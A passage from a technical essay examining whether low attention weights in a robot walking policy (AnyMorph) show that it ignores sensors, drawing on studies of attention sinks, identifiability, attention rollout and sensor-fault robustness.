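*One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied sinks in diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked words over many steps. Every token can attend to every other, as in the *AnyMorph* encoder. The average value vector had a length of 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. The sinks moved from one token to another between steps. When Zhang and colleagues trained models with an extra token that could attend only to itself, much of the attention went to this token, and the models did better on most tests. The token held no information about the text, so a large weight on it could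 not mean that the model was using part of the text.

A sink among the humanoid's sensors would make both the bright and the dark cells of the plot misleading. The sink's cell would be bright although the policy gains nothing from the reading. If the sink took 90% of the attention, the other 161 sensors would share 10%, or about 0.0006 each, and nearly all of them would look dark. On the no-op theory, such a head does collect little from the dark sensors. The policy would then have to get its sensor information from other heads or layers, and the plot would show a part of the network that hardly matters.

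Moving sinks would brighten a plot of episode maxima, because a sensor that served as a sink for a single step would look bright for the whole episode. The *AnyMorph* plot is mostly dark, so any sinks it contains must have stayed on a few sensors.

Readings that never change are the most natural candidates for sinks. Each limb of the humanoid has four readings for its type and one for its joint range, so 45 of the 162 readings are constant. Weight on one of these tokens doesn't mean the policy is using the reading in the ordinary sense, because the reading contains no information about the current step. The token may supply a useful constant, or the encoder may have moved other sensors' readings into it.

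Nobody can tell from the plot alone whether this policy has sinks. Theory can't answer the question either because, according to the survey, researchers still don't understand how sinks develop during training or why their value vectors become short.

### Different weights that give the same output

Brunner and colleagues also objected that a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights. They call the weights *identifiable* if someone could work them out from the output and the value vectors, and prove that the weights usually aren't identifiable when there are more tokens than dimensions in a value vector.

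*AnyMorph* divides 128 dimensions between two heads, so each has 64. Finding a head's 162 attention weights from its output means solving 65 equations, one for each dimension and one because the weights sum to one. That leaves at least 162 − 65 = 97 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. The weights must also stay above zero, but Brunner and colleagues show that this still leaves infinitely many solutions, because every softmax weight is positive and can fall a little.

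The four-sensor example has only one dimension, so it is easy to find other weights that give the same output. The original weights put 84% on the knee angle and 0.6% on the foot contact, and give an output of about 0.40. Putting 70% on the foot contact, which had looked ignored, 30% on the hip velocity, and nothing on the knee angle or the fourth sensor also gives (0.7 × 1) + (0.3 × −1) = 0.40.

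By Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result in geometry, any weighted average of points in 64 dimensions is also a weighted average of at most 65 of them. So for each of the humanoid's heads, at any given step, some set of weights with at least 97 exact zeros would have produced the same output vector. The list of sensors with near-zero weights is therefore only one of many such lists consistent with that output.

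The proof doesn't show that the policy could have used any of these other weights. The network computes its weights from queries and keys, which produce one set of weights for a given input. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues left out this calculation, and that the size of the key vectors also affects whether the weights are identifiable. As Brunner and colleagues note, near-zero weights restrict the alternatives further, because weights can't be negative and so one near zero can't decrease much.

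Two sets of weights that give the same output at one moment respond differently when a reading changes. If the knee's value rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.084 with the original weights but doesn't change with the alternative ones. The slope derived above depends on the weights the network computed, so the bound on a sensor's contribution still holds. The proof is a good reason not to treat a pattern of weights as the only explanation of an output, but it is not evidence that a sensor with a tiny weight has a large effect.

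Brunner and colleagues suggest correcting for this problem with *effective attention*, which removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this eliminated the peak of attention on the separator token in the middle layers. However, the corrected weights can be negative and no longer sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose weights are non-negative and still sum to one.

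Effective attention is also a poor guide to which sensors matter when most of the weight pattern is free to vary. In the four-sensor example, the corrected weights are proportional to the sensors' values, at 0.03 for the knee angle, −0.06 for the hip velocity, 0.13 for the torso height and 0.06 for the foot contact. The foot contact gets twice the weight of the knee angle, although deleting the foot contact changes the output by 0.003 and deleting the knee angle changes it by 0.546.

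### Norm-weighted attention and attention rollout

Kobayashi and colleagues propose a simpler correction, often called norm-weighted attention, which replaces each weight with the length of the vector that the token contributes. They tried it on the cross-attention of a German-to-English translation model to find which German word each English word came from, and it matched human judgements better than the weights did. Applied to *AnyMorph*, it would reveal any dark cell with an unusually long value vector.

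Norm-weighted attention doesn't account for direction, so two large contributions that cancel each other both look important. It also counts the whole value vector of a constant reading, even though nothing in that vector responds to the robot's movement. And it covers only one layer at a time, so mixing in the encoder affects it as much as it affects plain attention weights.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout as a way to trace information from the inputs to the later layers. Rollout resembles the path matrix from the previous section, but it multiplies soft weights along each route instead of counting open routes. In the usual version, each layer's attention matrix is averaged over its heads to give A, which is then replaced with ½(A + I), where I again represents the residual connection. The rollout is the product of these matrices across all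 the layers.

In the earlier example of the foot, knee and hip, suppose the knee gives the foot a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and the hip gives the knee a weight of 0.5 in the second. The rollout from foot to hip is then ½ × 0.6 × ½ × 0.5 = 0.075. For *AnyMorph*, one would have to extend the method to link the encoder's layers with the cross-attention in each decoder layer.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) applied rollout to networks that, like *AnyMorph*, have one token for each number in the input. The networks estimate a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables. The paper compared rollout's scores with those of a standard gradient-based method. On average, the two methods shared 50% to 78% of their six highest-ranked variables, depending on the number of layers. Over all 72 variables, the correlation between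 the rankings was close to zero. Rollout was of some use for finding important inputs, but these results give no reason to trust it to find ignored ones.

Another reason not to use rollout for that purpose is that it makes every input look used. In the networks with three layers, the scores were so nearly equal that at most five of the 72 variables could have had a share of zero. The rows of the rollout matrix, which show where each token's information comes from, also became more alike with every layer. On a scale where 0 means all rows are identical and 1 means at least two rows have nothing in common, they scored 0.17 with three layers and 0.047 with five. Most of this probably comes from the method itself. Rollout treats the residual connection as exactly half of each layer, so the share guaranteed to come from a token's own input is only 1/8 after three layers and 1/32 after five, whatever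 the network has learned.

Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and everything that happens between the attention layers, so Biccari and colleagues don't present their scores as explanations of the predictions. An earlier paper, *AtMan* (2023), reports a precision of 23.1 for rollout at picking out the relevant part of a text, against 73.7 for its own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output. The comparison was somewhat unfair to rollout, which wasn't designed for the text-generating models it was tested on.

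One could use the gradient through the entire network to calculate how the torque responds to a small change in a reading, instead of correcting the attention weights. This calculation includes the effects of the value vectors, the mixing, the earlier layers and the changes in the query. However, it describes only small changes around the readings that occurred, and a broken sensor's reading can be far outside that range.

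## Whether attention stays low when the sensor's reading changes

A low attention weight limits a sensor's contribution only while the weight stays low. The *AnyMorph* plot shows maximum attention weights from an episode with working sensors, but each weight depends on the sensor's reading. A fault changes the reading, so it can also raise the weight. Readers of the plot also disagree about whether a dark cell would stay dark if its sensor broke.

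### How a weight of 0.001 can become 0.52

The effect is easiest to see in the odds of a sensor, which are its weight divided by the total weight of all the others, a / (1 − a). The softmax exponentiates the scores, so if one sensor's score rises by Δ and the other scores stay the same, its odds grow by a factor of e^Δ. Its new weight is

a′ = a e^Δ / (1 − a + a e^Δ)

A sensor with an attention weight w of 0.001 has odds, w / (1 − w), of about 0.001. If its score rises by 7 and the other scores stay the same, its odds grow by a factor of e^7, or about 1,097, to about 1.098. Its new weight is 1.098 / 2.098, or about 0.52, and every other sensor's weight falls by more than half.

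| Rise in score | New weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.129 |
| 7 | 0.523 |
| 9 | 0.890 |

Extrapolating linearly from the slope at the original weight would miss this. The slope is about 0.001 per unit of score, so the predicted weight after a rise of 7 would be only 0.008.

A mostly dark attention plot with a few bright cells suggests that score differences of this size are normal for the policy. If two sensors have weights of 0.5 and 0.001 at the same step, their scores differ by ln(500), or about 6.2. This doesn't prove that a single sensor's score could change that much, because part of the difference may come from which sensors they are rather than from their readings.

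Smaller rises in score are enough when many sensors fail together. Suppose that 81 of the humanoid's 162 sensors each have an attention weight of 0.001, and that faults raise each of their scores by 3. If only one of them failed, its weight would rise to only 0.02. When all 81 fail, their combined share of the attention rises from 8% to 64%.

### Noise, blank values, frozen values and offsets

How far the score moves depends on the fault. Suppose that the torso's tilt stays between −0.2 and 0.2 radians in a steady walk, that the tilt sensor has a weight of 0.001 when it reads zero, and that its score rises by 3 for each radian. If the query and the other sensors' scores stay fixed, four common faults have these effects:

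| State of the sensor | Readings | Highest weight in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Working | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Blank (always zero) | 0 | 0.001 |
| Frozen at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Constant offset of 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.035 |
| Random noise with standard deviation 1 | About −3.2 to 3.2 | 0.94 |

Noise changes the key at every step, so if any reading would draw high attention, it is likely to occur at some point in a long episode. In this example, the weight exceeds 0.1 at only about 6% of the steps, but its highest value is nearly 1. Equal rises and falls in the score don't cancel out, because a weight of 0.001 can rise much further than it can fall. If the noise raises the score by 3 half the time and lowers it by 3 the other half, the average weight is about ten times the original.

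A blank value changes the key once, and the key then stays constant. This does no harm to the tilt sensor, because zero is an ordinary tilt, but zero is far from ordinary for a height sensor that normally reads 1.4 metres. If the height sensor's score falls by 5 for each metre of height, a blank reading raises the score by 7, which increases a weight of 0.001 to 0.52.

When a sensor freezes, its key stays at a value the policy has produced before, but the query and the other keys continue to change. If a foot-contact sensor freezes while the foot is on the ground, it keeps the key for ground contact as the leg swings forward, and the motor's query may then match that key well. A frozen reading is also more unusual for some policies than for others. The policy of Chiappa and colleagues computes each sensor's key from its last 30 steps, and a walking robot's joint sensors would rarely produce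 30 identical readings in a row.

If the score depends on the reading in a simple way, a constant offset moves the key by a similar amount throughout the episode. In the example, the offset multiplies the odds by about 20 at every step, so the attention weights still rise and fall with the gait, but at a higher level.

Faults can also lower a sensor's attention weight, and research on image classifiers suggests that this may be common for ordinary damage. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) reports that networks with attention can effectively ignore naturally corrupted image patches and still classify the image correctly, but that they attend strongly to patches an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), corrupted patches in the background drew a little attention, but most of it stayed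 on the main object. That result comes from attention rollout, which is a poor tool for showing that a network ignores something. *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction* (2022) found that ordinary self-attention maps were less stable under noise, blur and simulated weather than those of its own method. A broken sensor therefore won't necessarily attract attention, but a low weight while the sensor works doesn't guarantee a low weight after it breaks.

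### Bounded scores and fixed keys

A designer could prevent the jump by limiting the scores, for example to between −1 and 1. No score could then rise by more than 2, so a weight of 0.001 could grow to 0.007 at most. But the same limit would stop a head from giving any one of 162 sensors more than 4.4% of its attention. To put 90% on one sensor, a head needs scores that differ by at least 7.3, and a faulty sensor's score could then rise by that much. Limiting the scores therefore protects only a policy that spreads its attention widely.

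Keys that don't depend on the reading avoid this trade-off. In *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation*, Xiong, Beck and Whiteson (2023) describe a walking policy that computes its queries and keys only from a description of the robot's body, such as the size and mass of each limb. The readings enter only through the values. They argue that which limbs matter to each other often depends on the body rather than on its posture. For instance, someone reaching for an object attends more to the arm than to the legs, whether sitting or standing.

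The attention weights in this policy are the same at every step for a given robot, so one step is enough to find the maximum weight, and a faulty reading can't change it. A fault can still do harm through the value that the weight multiplies, but its direct effect in each layer is proportional to a known weight. On robots with body shapes the policy had not trained on, fixed attention raised the average return from 1,266 to 1,439 on flat ground and from 312 to 468 on a slope, although these averages come from only three training runs.

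### Sinusoidal inputs in AnyMorph

*AnyMorph* has neither safeguard in full. Its keys depend on the readings, and each reading enters the network as the sines and cosines of 48 angles. When the reading changes by 1, the slowest-changing angle changes by 0.1 radians and the fastest by 1,000 radians.

This gives some protection against extreme readings. A sensor stuck at one million still produces numbers between −1 and 1, so a large reading alone can't create an enormous key. But the key's direction can still change a great deal. An offset of only 0.01 turns the 12 fastest hands by more than one radian, and an offset of 1 does so for 36 of the 48.

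A normal walk tests only some of these changes. As a joint swings through 0.4 radians, the fastest hand goes round about 64 times and passes through all its positions, but the slowest moves only about two degrees. A faulty reading of 3 would put the slower hands in positions that never occur in the walk, so a plot of the walk doesn't show the attention weight there. The policy probably met some unusual readings in training, when the robot fell more often, but the plot doesn't cover those either.

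The 45 constant readings, such as the limb types, are an extreme case because each has only one value in the plotted episode. When Trabucco and colleagues replaced sensors with random noise, any of these readings that they included varied for the first time.

The best argument that attention would stay low is that 32 of the 128 numbers in each token identify the sensor, and a fault can't alter those. The network may have learned to give a sensor a low score because of its identity, whatever its reading. However, the identity and the reading pass together through three encoder layers before the cross-attention shown in the plot. By then, a faulty reading may also have changed the tokens of working sensors, so attention may rise for one of them instead of for the faulty sensor.

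The choice of layer matters here too. Kurin and colleagues found that attention in their walking policy changed more slowly during a walk in the earlier layers than in the later ones, and that one upper leg received the most attention when it was near the ground. If *AnyMorph* behaves similarly, the plot shows one of the layers whose attention weights are most likely to change with the readings.

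### AttentionAgent and the changed backgrounds

The clearest example of attention moving to an input that a policy had seemed to ignore comes from a car-racing game. Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built a policy called AttentionAgent that sees the track from above and controls the steering, accelerator and brake. It works as follows:

- It divides the screen into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels and computes a query and a key from the contents of each.
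- Each patch distributes one vote among all the patches, using softmax weights.
- The policy keeps the 10 patches with the most votes and passes only their positions to a small controller, which chooses the action.

The controller never receives the contents of any patch, and it receives nothing from the 519 that lose the vote. But the vote depends on the contents of all 529 patches, so a change in any of them can alter which ten win. Excluding a patch may therefore not be a much stronger guarantee that the controller ignores it than giving it a small weight.

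Tang and colleagues found a consistent pattern in the votes across 20 test episodes of normal play. The winning patches were mostly on the edges of the road, and moved to the bends before the car turned. The patches with almost no votes were mostly featureless. Anyone who judged the policy by these episodes would have concluded that it ignores the grass.

They then changed the screen without retraining the policy. Tang and Ha later tested the same design on four more backgrounds, replacing the green grass with pictures. The scores below are averages over 100 episodes, except for the noise background, where the number of episodes is not given.

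| Screen | Tested by | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tang and colleagues | 914 |
| Slightly different road and grass colours | Tang and colleagues | 866 |
| Black bars at both sides | Tang and colleagues | 900 |
| Red blob near the car | Tang and colleagues | 898 |
| Random noise as background | Tang and colleagues | −58 |
| Original | Tang and Ha | 901 |
| Picture labelled "KOF" | Tang and Ha | −81 |
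| Picture of Mount Fuji | Tang and Ha | −57 |
| Ukiyo-e (Japanese print) | Tang and Ha | −107 |
| Picture labelled "DS" | Tang and Ha | −56 |

A score above 900 counts as solving the game. The car earns up to 1,000 points for covering the whole track and loses 0.1 at each step, so a car that covers none of it in 1,000 steps scores −100. Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, which describes a successor to AttentionAgent, add that a car that goes far off the track loses 100 points and the episode ends. The negative scores therefore mean the car covered very little of the track.

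The results under mild changes support the idea that selective attention makes a policy robust. Three other methods' scores each fell much more than AttentionAgent's in at least one of the same tests. One dropped from 901 to 166 when the black bars appeared. AttentionAgent also performed fairly well under similar changes in a second game, where the player dodges fireballs. Its average score fell from 1,125 to 934 with higher walls, and fell less with a new floor texture or a block of text on the screen.

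The new backgrounds left the road visible but changed which patches were selected. With the noise background, all the selected patches were on the noise. The controller receives only the patches' positions from the screen, so the failure must have come from the selection. Pinto and Tavares explain that such a change is so damaging in this kind of design because the controller can't tell from the coordinates what the selected regions contain, so it relies on them always being of the same kind. When Tang and colleagues added a second, false lane beside the road, the selected patches moved to it and the car crossed over and drove there.

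When trained from scratch on the noise background, the policy averaged 577 with ten patches and 660 with twenty, although it still selected only noise. As Tang and Ha suggest in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), it seems to have learned to locate the road from the number of selected patches on each side of the road. If so, the policy depended on the road without selecting any patch of it, because the road showed up as a gap in the noise.

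Two differences from *AnyMorph* probably make AttentionAgent's attention more likely to shift when its inputs change. Its patches have no identifiers, so their votes depend entirely on their contents, and a new background changes hundreds of patches at once. It also keeps or drops each patch completely, so a small change in the votes can replace one position with another. The case shows that a stable pattern of near-zero attention can break down when the inputs receiving it change, but not how often this happens in walking policies.

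Training can make the selection more stable. Tang and Ha put a second attention layer in front of AttentionAgent. This lowered the agent's score on the original screen to 801 but raised it to between 503 and 661 on three of the four new backgrounds. The agent scored only 171 on the fourth.

### How many episodes, bodies and disturbances a maximum must cover

Even with working sensors, one episode is a small sample. If the robot stumbles in one episode out of 20, a single recording has a 95% chance of containing no stumble. A researcher needs 59 episodes for a 95% chance of recording at least one stumble, or 299 if the robot stumbles in only one episode out of 100. The thousand steps within an episode are a poor substitute for more episodes, because a steady walk repeats the same stride many times.

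Each cell shows a maximum attention weight, so adding episodes can brighten cells but never darken them. A plot from one episode therefore shows at least as many dark cells as a plot that includes more episodes. Pushing the robot or tilting the ground would reveal rare high weights sooner than waiting for the robot to stumble.

The plot also covers only the humanoid, one of six bodies that the policy trained on in that task. The others lack one or more limbs. Chiappa and colleagues, who tested their policy on 100 new bodies at each level of change, found that the attention pattern shifted with the shape of the body. The pattern also differed between training runs, so a claim about the design, rather than one trained network, needs plots from several runs.

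Low attention in recordings without faults doesn't show that attention will stay low when a sensor fails. A recording has to include the kind of change that the claim is about. AttentionAgent's 20 consistent episodes all had green grass, so more episodes like them would not have shown how its attention responds to grass of another color. Some combinations of faults and disturbances also need testing, because a faulty foot sensor may attract attention only during a stumble.

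### Recomputing the maximum with broken sensors

A defender of the *AnyMorph* interpretation can reply that this is easy to check. Trabucco and colleagues already ran the policy with noisy sensors, and could have recorded the attention weights during those runs. One could also take the states from a normal episode, replace one reading at a time with many other values, and recompute the weights without running the simulator. Testing 100 values for each of 162 sensors at 1,000 steps takes about 16 million evaluations of a network that fits on one graphics card.

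If a sensor's attention weight stayed below 0.004 for every reading tested, the objection about changing keys would no longer apply to those readings and states. The bound from the previous section would then also hold during the fault, as long as the researcher measured the value vector with the faulty reading.

Replaying a normal episode leaves out the states that the robot would reach after acting on a wrong reading. Running the robot with the fault includes those states, but if the robot falls after 50 steps, the maximum attention covers only those 50 steps and may be low for that reason.

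Even if the maximum attention weight stays low when a sensor fails, the sensor could still affect the policy through other tokens and earlier layers, or through many small weights combined. A high maximum would not prove that the fault does harm either, because extra attention changes little if the sensor's value vector is close to the head's output. Running the robot with a broken sensor also gives its return, which measures the harm directly. The recorded weights would then be most useful for explaining why the return fell or did not.

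## Whether robustness to broken sensors comes from ignoring them

Trabucco and colleagues found dark cells in the attention plot of a policy that tolerated broken sensors, and proposed that the dark cells explain the tolerance. But a policy can also keep working for reasons unrelated to ignoring the broken sensor. Experiments on other robots, a racing car and a fusion reactor suggest that these reasons are common.

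### Three explanations and what each predicts

There are three main explanations for a policy that survives the loss of a sensor:

- Ignoring: the policy never used the sensor.
- Redundancy: the policy uses the sensor, but can get the same information from others.
- Fault training: the policy uses the sensor while it works, but has learned in training to act without it.

They predict different results when an experimenter breaks things on purpose:

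| Experiment | Ignoring | Redundancy | Fault training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sensor | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Make its readings wrong | No effect | Possible harm, since the policy still uses them | Little effect if training included similar errors |
| Break it together with its substitutes | No effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| Train the same network without faults | Equally robust | Equally robust | Much less robust |

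Redundancy and fault training often work together. Training can't restore information that no working sensor provides, so a policy that learns to cope with a fault usually learns to get the information elsewhere. But overlapping sensors help little if the policy has never learned to switch between them.

### Robot arms that ignored their instructions

The clearest case of ignoring an input involves written instructions. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten versions of robot-arm models that receive camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup". Rewording the instructions hurt performance less on average than five of the other six disturbances they tried. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 81.5% of episodes, down from 97.1%.

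Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for this. The model might understand language well, it might pick out a few keywords, or it might hardly use the instruction at all. They first left the instruction blank. On a set of tasks with varied objects, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as it had with the instruction, and its success rate fell substantially only on a set of long tasks.

The blank-instruction test can't distinguish a model that ignores instructions from one that uses them but can also infer the task from a familiar scene. So Fei and colleagues also gave instructions that conflicted with the scene's usual task, such as asking for the tomato sauce instead of the soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. A model that used both the instruction and the scene should have changed its behaviour at least some of the time. Its tolerance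 of rewording was therefore real, but it came from ignoring instructions, which also left the robot unable to follow new ones.

A researcher could easily overextend this result. In a later study, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments and traced the effect on how two other models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, compute their movements. In both models, the computations changed little when the wording became more abstract or mentioned an object that wasn't there, but changed a lot when the instruction was blank and especially when a direction was reversed, such as "right" instead of "left". A researcher who had tested only the first two changes might have concluded that these models ignore language too.

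A policy might tolerate random noise in a joint reading and still fail when the reading is off by a constant amount. Tolerating one kind of fault is therefore evidence that the policy ignores the sensor only if that fault would have made the policy fail had it used the sensor.

### Cameras that can stand in for each other

Fei and colleagues also found a case of redundancy. Changes in lighting lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 11.3 percentage points when it had one camera overlooking the scene and another on the robot's wrist. The success rate of a version with only the scene camera fell by 27.1 points. The researchers suggest that the wrist camera's close-up view changes less with the lighting.

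To test whether the models used their cameras at all, the researchers replaced the images with black frames. With both cameras black, success fell to nearly zero. With only the scene camera black, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. These three models did use the scene camera, since success fell considerably without it, but the other camera could supply part of the information they needed.

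Redundancy can also make an attention plot dark. In the earlier example, 150 sensors each have a weight of 0.004 and together have 60% of a motor's attention. Suppose they all measure roughly the same quantity and the network uses the readings as values. Replacing 75 of the readings with independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds an error of only about 0.035 to the output, because the errors largely cancel. The true signal from the group falls by half. This policy would have 150 dark cells and tolerate a lot of noise, but still depend heavily on the group. The humanoid's readings differ from one another much more than these do, so cancellation would help less there.

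### Training a racing car with sensors switched off

For about a decade, engineers have trained policies to handle sensor faults. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, introduced a method called sensor dropout for a simulated racing car. The car had three groups of inputs: physical measurements such as speed and position, a laser range finder, and a camera. During training, sensor dropout randomly switched off groups, but never all three at once, and scaled up the remaining inputs to compensate.

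Adding noise to the inputs after training lowered the policy's score by 9.8%. The score of a comparison system fell by 51.7%, but that system consisted of three single-sensor policies and a controller that chose between them, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. Another test isolates it better by comparing two policies with the same inputs, only one of which was trained with dropout. The policy trained without dropout performed dramatically worse when it lost the camera, while the one trained with dropout could drive even without both the camera and the laser.

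Liu and colleagues then measured how strongly the car's actions responded to small changes in the camera images compared with the other two groups. They expressed this as a ratio, which is 1 when the policy is equally sensitive to both. With one learning algorithm, dropout moved the ratio from 1.65 to 1.28, and with another from 1.46 to 1.17. So the more robust policies divided their reliance more evenly, which is roughly the opposite of concentrating on a few inputs and ignoring the rest. (A ratio can't show whether the policy became more or less sensitive overall.)

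### A four-legged robot with half its readings missing

In *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to a policy with an attention mechanism much like that of *AnyMorph*. Their method, MSTA, gives each of 49 readings its own token at each of 15 recent time steps, making 735 tokens. The policy learned to imitate a teacher that had access to information available only in the simulator, first from recordings of the teacher and then from its own attempts at walking. They selected a version trained with 75% of the tokens removed at random in the first stage and 50% in the second.

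They then tested it with different shares of tokens missing. The scores below are total rewards as a fraction of the teacher's:

| Terrain | None missing | 25% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth slope | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Rough slope | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Stairs up | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Stairs down | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Separate obstacles | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

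Versions trained without missing tokens performed very well with complete information but poorly when tokens were missing. They had the same attention mechanism and sensors, so neither attention nor overlapping sensors made them robust without suitable training.

If each token has an independent 50% chance of being removed, a given sensor keeps seven or eight of its last 15 readings on average, and the chance that it loses all 15 is about 1 in 33,000. In this test, the policy could therefore often replace a missing reading with a slightly older one from the same sensor.

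Removing whole sensors is a harder test. The policy still worked well without joint velocities, foot contacts, the body's rotation speed or its own previous action, which Liu and colleagues call "quite redundant". The other inputs were more critical. This makes sense, since a policy can estimate a joint's velocity from its last few positions but can't work out from other inputs which direction its user wants it to walk.

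Liu and colleagues next removed the joint velocities, foot contacts and rotation speed together, and shortened the history from 15 steps to seven, which left only 29% of the tokens. The policy had worked without each of these sensors individually, and also with a seven-step history, but it performed poorly with all of these changes at once until they trained it further. Ignoring the inputs can't explain this, because removing several ignored inputs should do no more harm than removing one. Redundancy can explain it, since the inputs may have been replacing each other. Fault training can also explain it, because the policy had not lost as much as 71% of its tokens in the second stage of training.

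Fault training can make a policy worse at using all of its sensors. In another version of MSTA, Liu and colleagues replaced missing tokens with a learned placeholder instead of deleting them. This version scored 0.82 on average with half the readings missing, but only 0.30 with none missing. Such a policy is robust to missing sensors partly because it has learned to expect missing readings.

MSTA handles missing inputs but not wrong ones, and Liu and colleagues note that a robot would still need a separate module to detect faulty sensors and remove their readings. The noise experiment on *AnyMorph* did not include such a module.

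### Black and frozen camera images

The most detailed comparison of missing and wrong inputs comes from *Blackout vs. Freeze*, in which Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 and GR00T with and without proprioception. They then made either the scene camera or the wrist camera go black, or freeze on its first image, from the start of the episode. These are the success rates over 450 simulated episodes for each combination:

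| Policy | Both cameras working | Scene black | Wrist black | Scene frozen | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with proprioception | 93.1% | 28.9% | 13.1% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 without | 94.4% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T with proprioception | 98.7% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| GR00T without | 97.1% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |

Freezing was at least as harmful as blackout in every case and usually much worse, although the policy loses the current view either way. A policy that ignored the camera would have done equally well with either fault. A frozen image looks normal but becomes more misleading as the robot moves. With the wrist camera frozen, the policies with proprioception at first moved the arm in almost exactly the same direction as with a working camera, but by steps 50 to 79 the two directions were essentially unrelated.

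Proprioception helped much more against blackout than against freezing. To find out what visual information it was replacing, Suh and colleagues edited the simulated images. When they hid the robot's arm links and gripper palm from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 63.3% of episodes with proprioception and 18.7% without it. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, it succeeded in 2.7% with or without proprioception, since joint readings can give the position of the arm but not of the objects.

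The scene camera still showed the objects during that last test, but the policy didn't use that information. When Suh and colleagues retrained π0.5 with the wrist camera black in 20% of the examples, its success rate with a black wrist camera rose from 20.7% to 73.3%. The other inputs had therefore contained enough information for most episodes, but the original policy had not learned to rely on them.

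The benefit was mostly specific to the fault in the training data. Blacking out the scene camera in training raised π0.5's success with that camera black from 22.0% to 94.0%, on average over two training runs. It also raised success with the scene camera frozen from 2.7% to 53.0%, but did not help when the wrist camera was black. After training with a black wrist camera, GR00T handled that fault very well (93.3% success on one set of tasks), but it still failed almost every time the wrist camera froze. These policies still used their cameras when the cameras worked, and had learned what to do when one went black.

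Some of the original damage came from how the policy reacted to a black image rather than from the missing information. When Suh and colleagues replaced the faulty scene camera's internal representation with the average representation of normal images, π0.5's success with that camera black rose from 22.7% to 64.7% without retraining. The method hardly helped when the wrist camera was black, and it made GR00T perform worse when the scene camera was black. A large drop in return after a fault therefore doesn't prove that a policy needed the current reading, because the form of the fault may have caused part of the drop.

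Success rates also don't measure all the harm a fault can cause. On one set of tasks, with the wrist camera faulty from the start of the episode, π0.5 succeeded in 21.3% of episodes when the image was black and in none when it was frozen. It pushed other objects out of place in 42.7% of episodes with the frozen image, compared with 5.3% with the black one. In tests on a real robot arm with a black scene camera image, π0.5 succeeded in nine out of ten trials, but it hit something it shouldn't have in two of those nine. A robot can therefore pass a robustness test based on return even when the fault makes it more dangerous.

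### Giving a policy the attention of a robust one

When one camera went black, the policies that Suh and colleagues had trained with blackouts gave more attention to the other camera. This shift may explain why the policies were robust, but it could also be a by-product of whatever made them robust. Suh and colleagues point out that their attention measurements can't establish the cause.

So they tried to produce the same shift in a policy without blackout training. In all the attention layers, they added one constant to the attention scores of the scene camera tokens, another to those of the wrist camera tokens, and a third to those of the proprioception tokens. They chose the constants so that the ratios between the three groups' attention matched those in the blackout-trained policies to within 1%.

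| π0.5 policy | Success with scene camera black | Success with wrist camera black |
|---|---|---|
| No blackout training | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| No blackout training, attention ratios matched | 26.7% | 22.7% |
| Blackout training | 94.7% | 72.7% |

For the scene camera, matching the ratios recovered only 6.4% of the benefit of training, and the uncertainty range (0% to 12.9%) includes zero. Other settings gave similar results. Cutting the weights on the black scene camera by a factor of about seven, before the softmax rescaled them, left success almost unchanged, at 23.3% compared with 24.7% without the cut. Increasing the weights on proprioception steadily lowered success until the robot failed in every episode.

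This is good evidence that these group totals are not enough to make the policy robust. It is weaker evidence against attention in general, because the experiment matched only the totals for three large groups. The trained policy may distribute its attention differently among the tokens within each image, and that could affect robustness.

To find where the improvement came from, Suh and colleagues copied parts of the blackout-trained network, one at a time, into the one without blackout training. With the scene camera black, copying the part that turns the policy's visual features and instruction into an internal representation raised success from 22.7% to 90.0%. Copying the part that computes the actions raised it only to 26.0%, although the attention shift had appeared in that part. The first part also affects what the second attends to, but the main change seems to be in how the network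 processes its inputs before it computes actions.

Masking a faulty camera's tokens gave mixed results. In the publicly released version of π0.5, hiding a frozen scene camera from the action part alone raised success from 1.3% to 4.0%. Hiding it from the rest of the network as well raised success to 47.3%, which suggests the misleading image had been reaching the actions through other tokens. Two other versions of the model showed no comparable gain. In *AnyMorph*, a faulty reading could likewise spread through the encoder even if it received little attention in the final layer.

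### The same sensor ranking with different robustness

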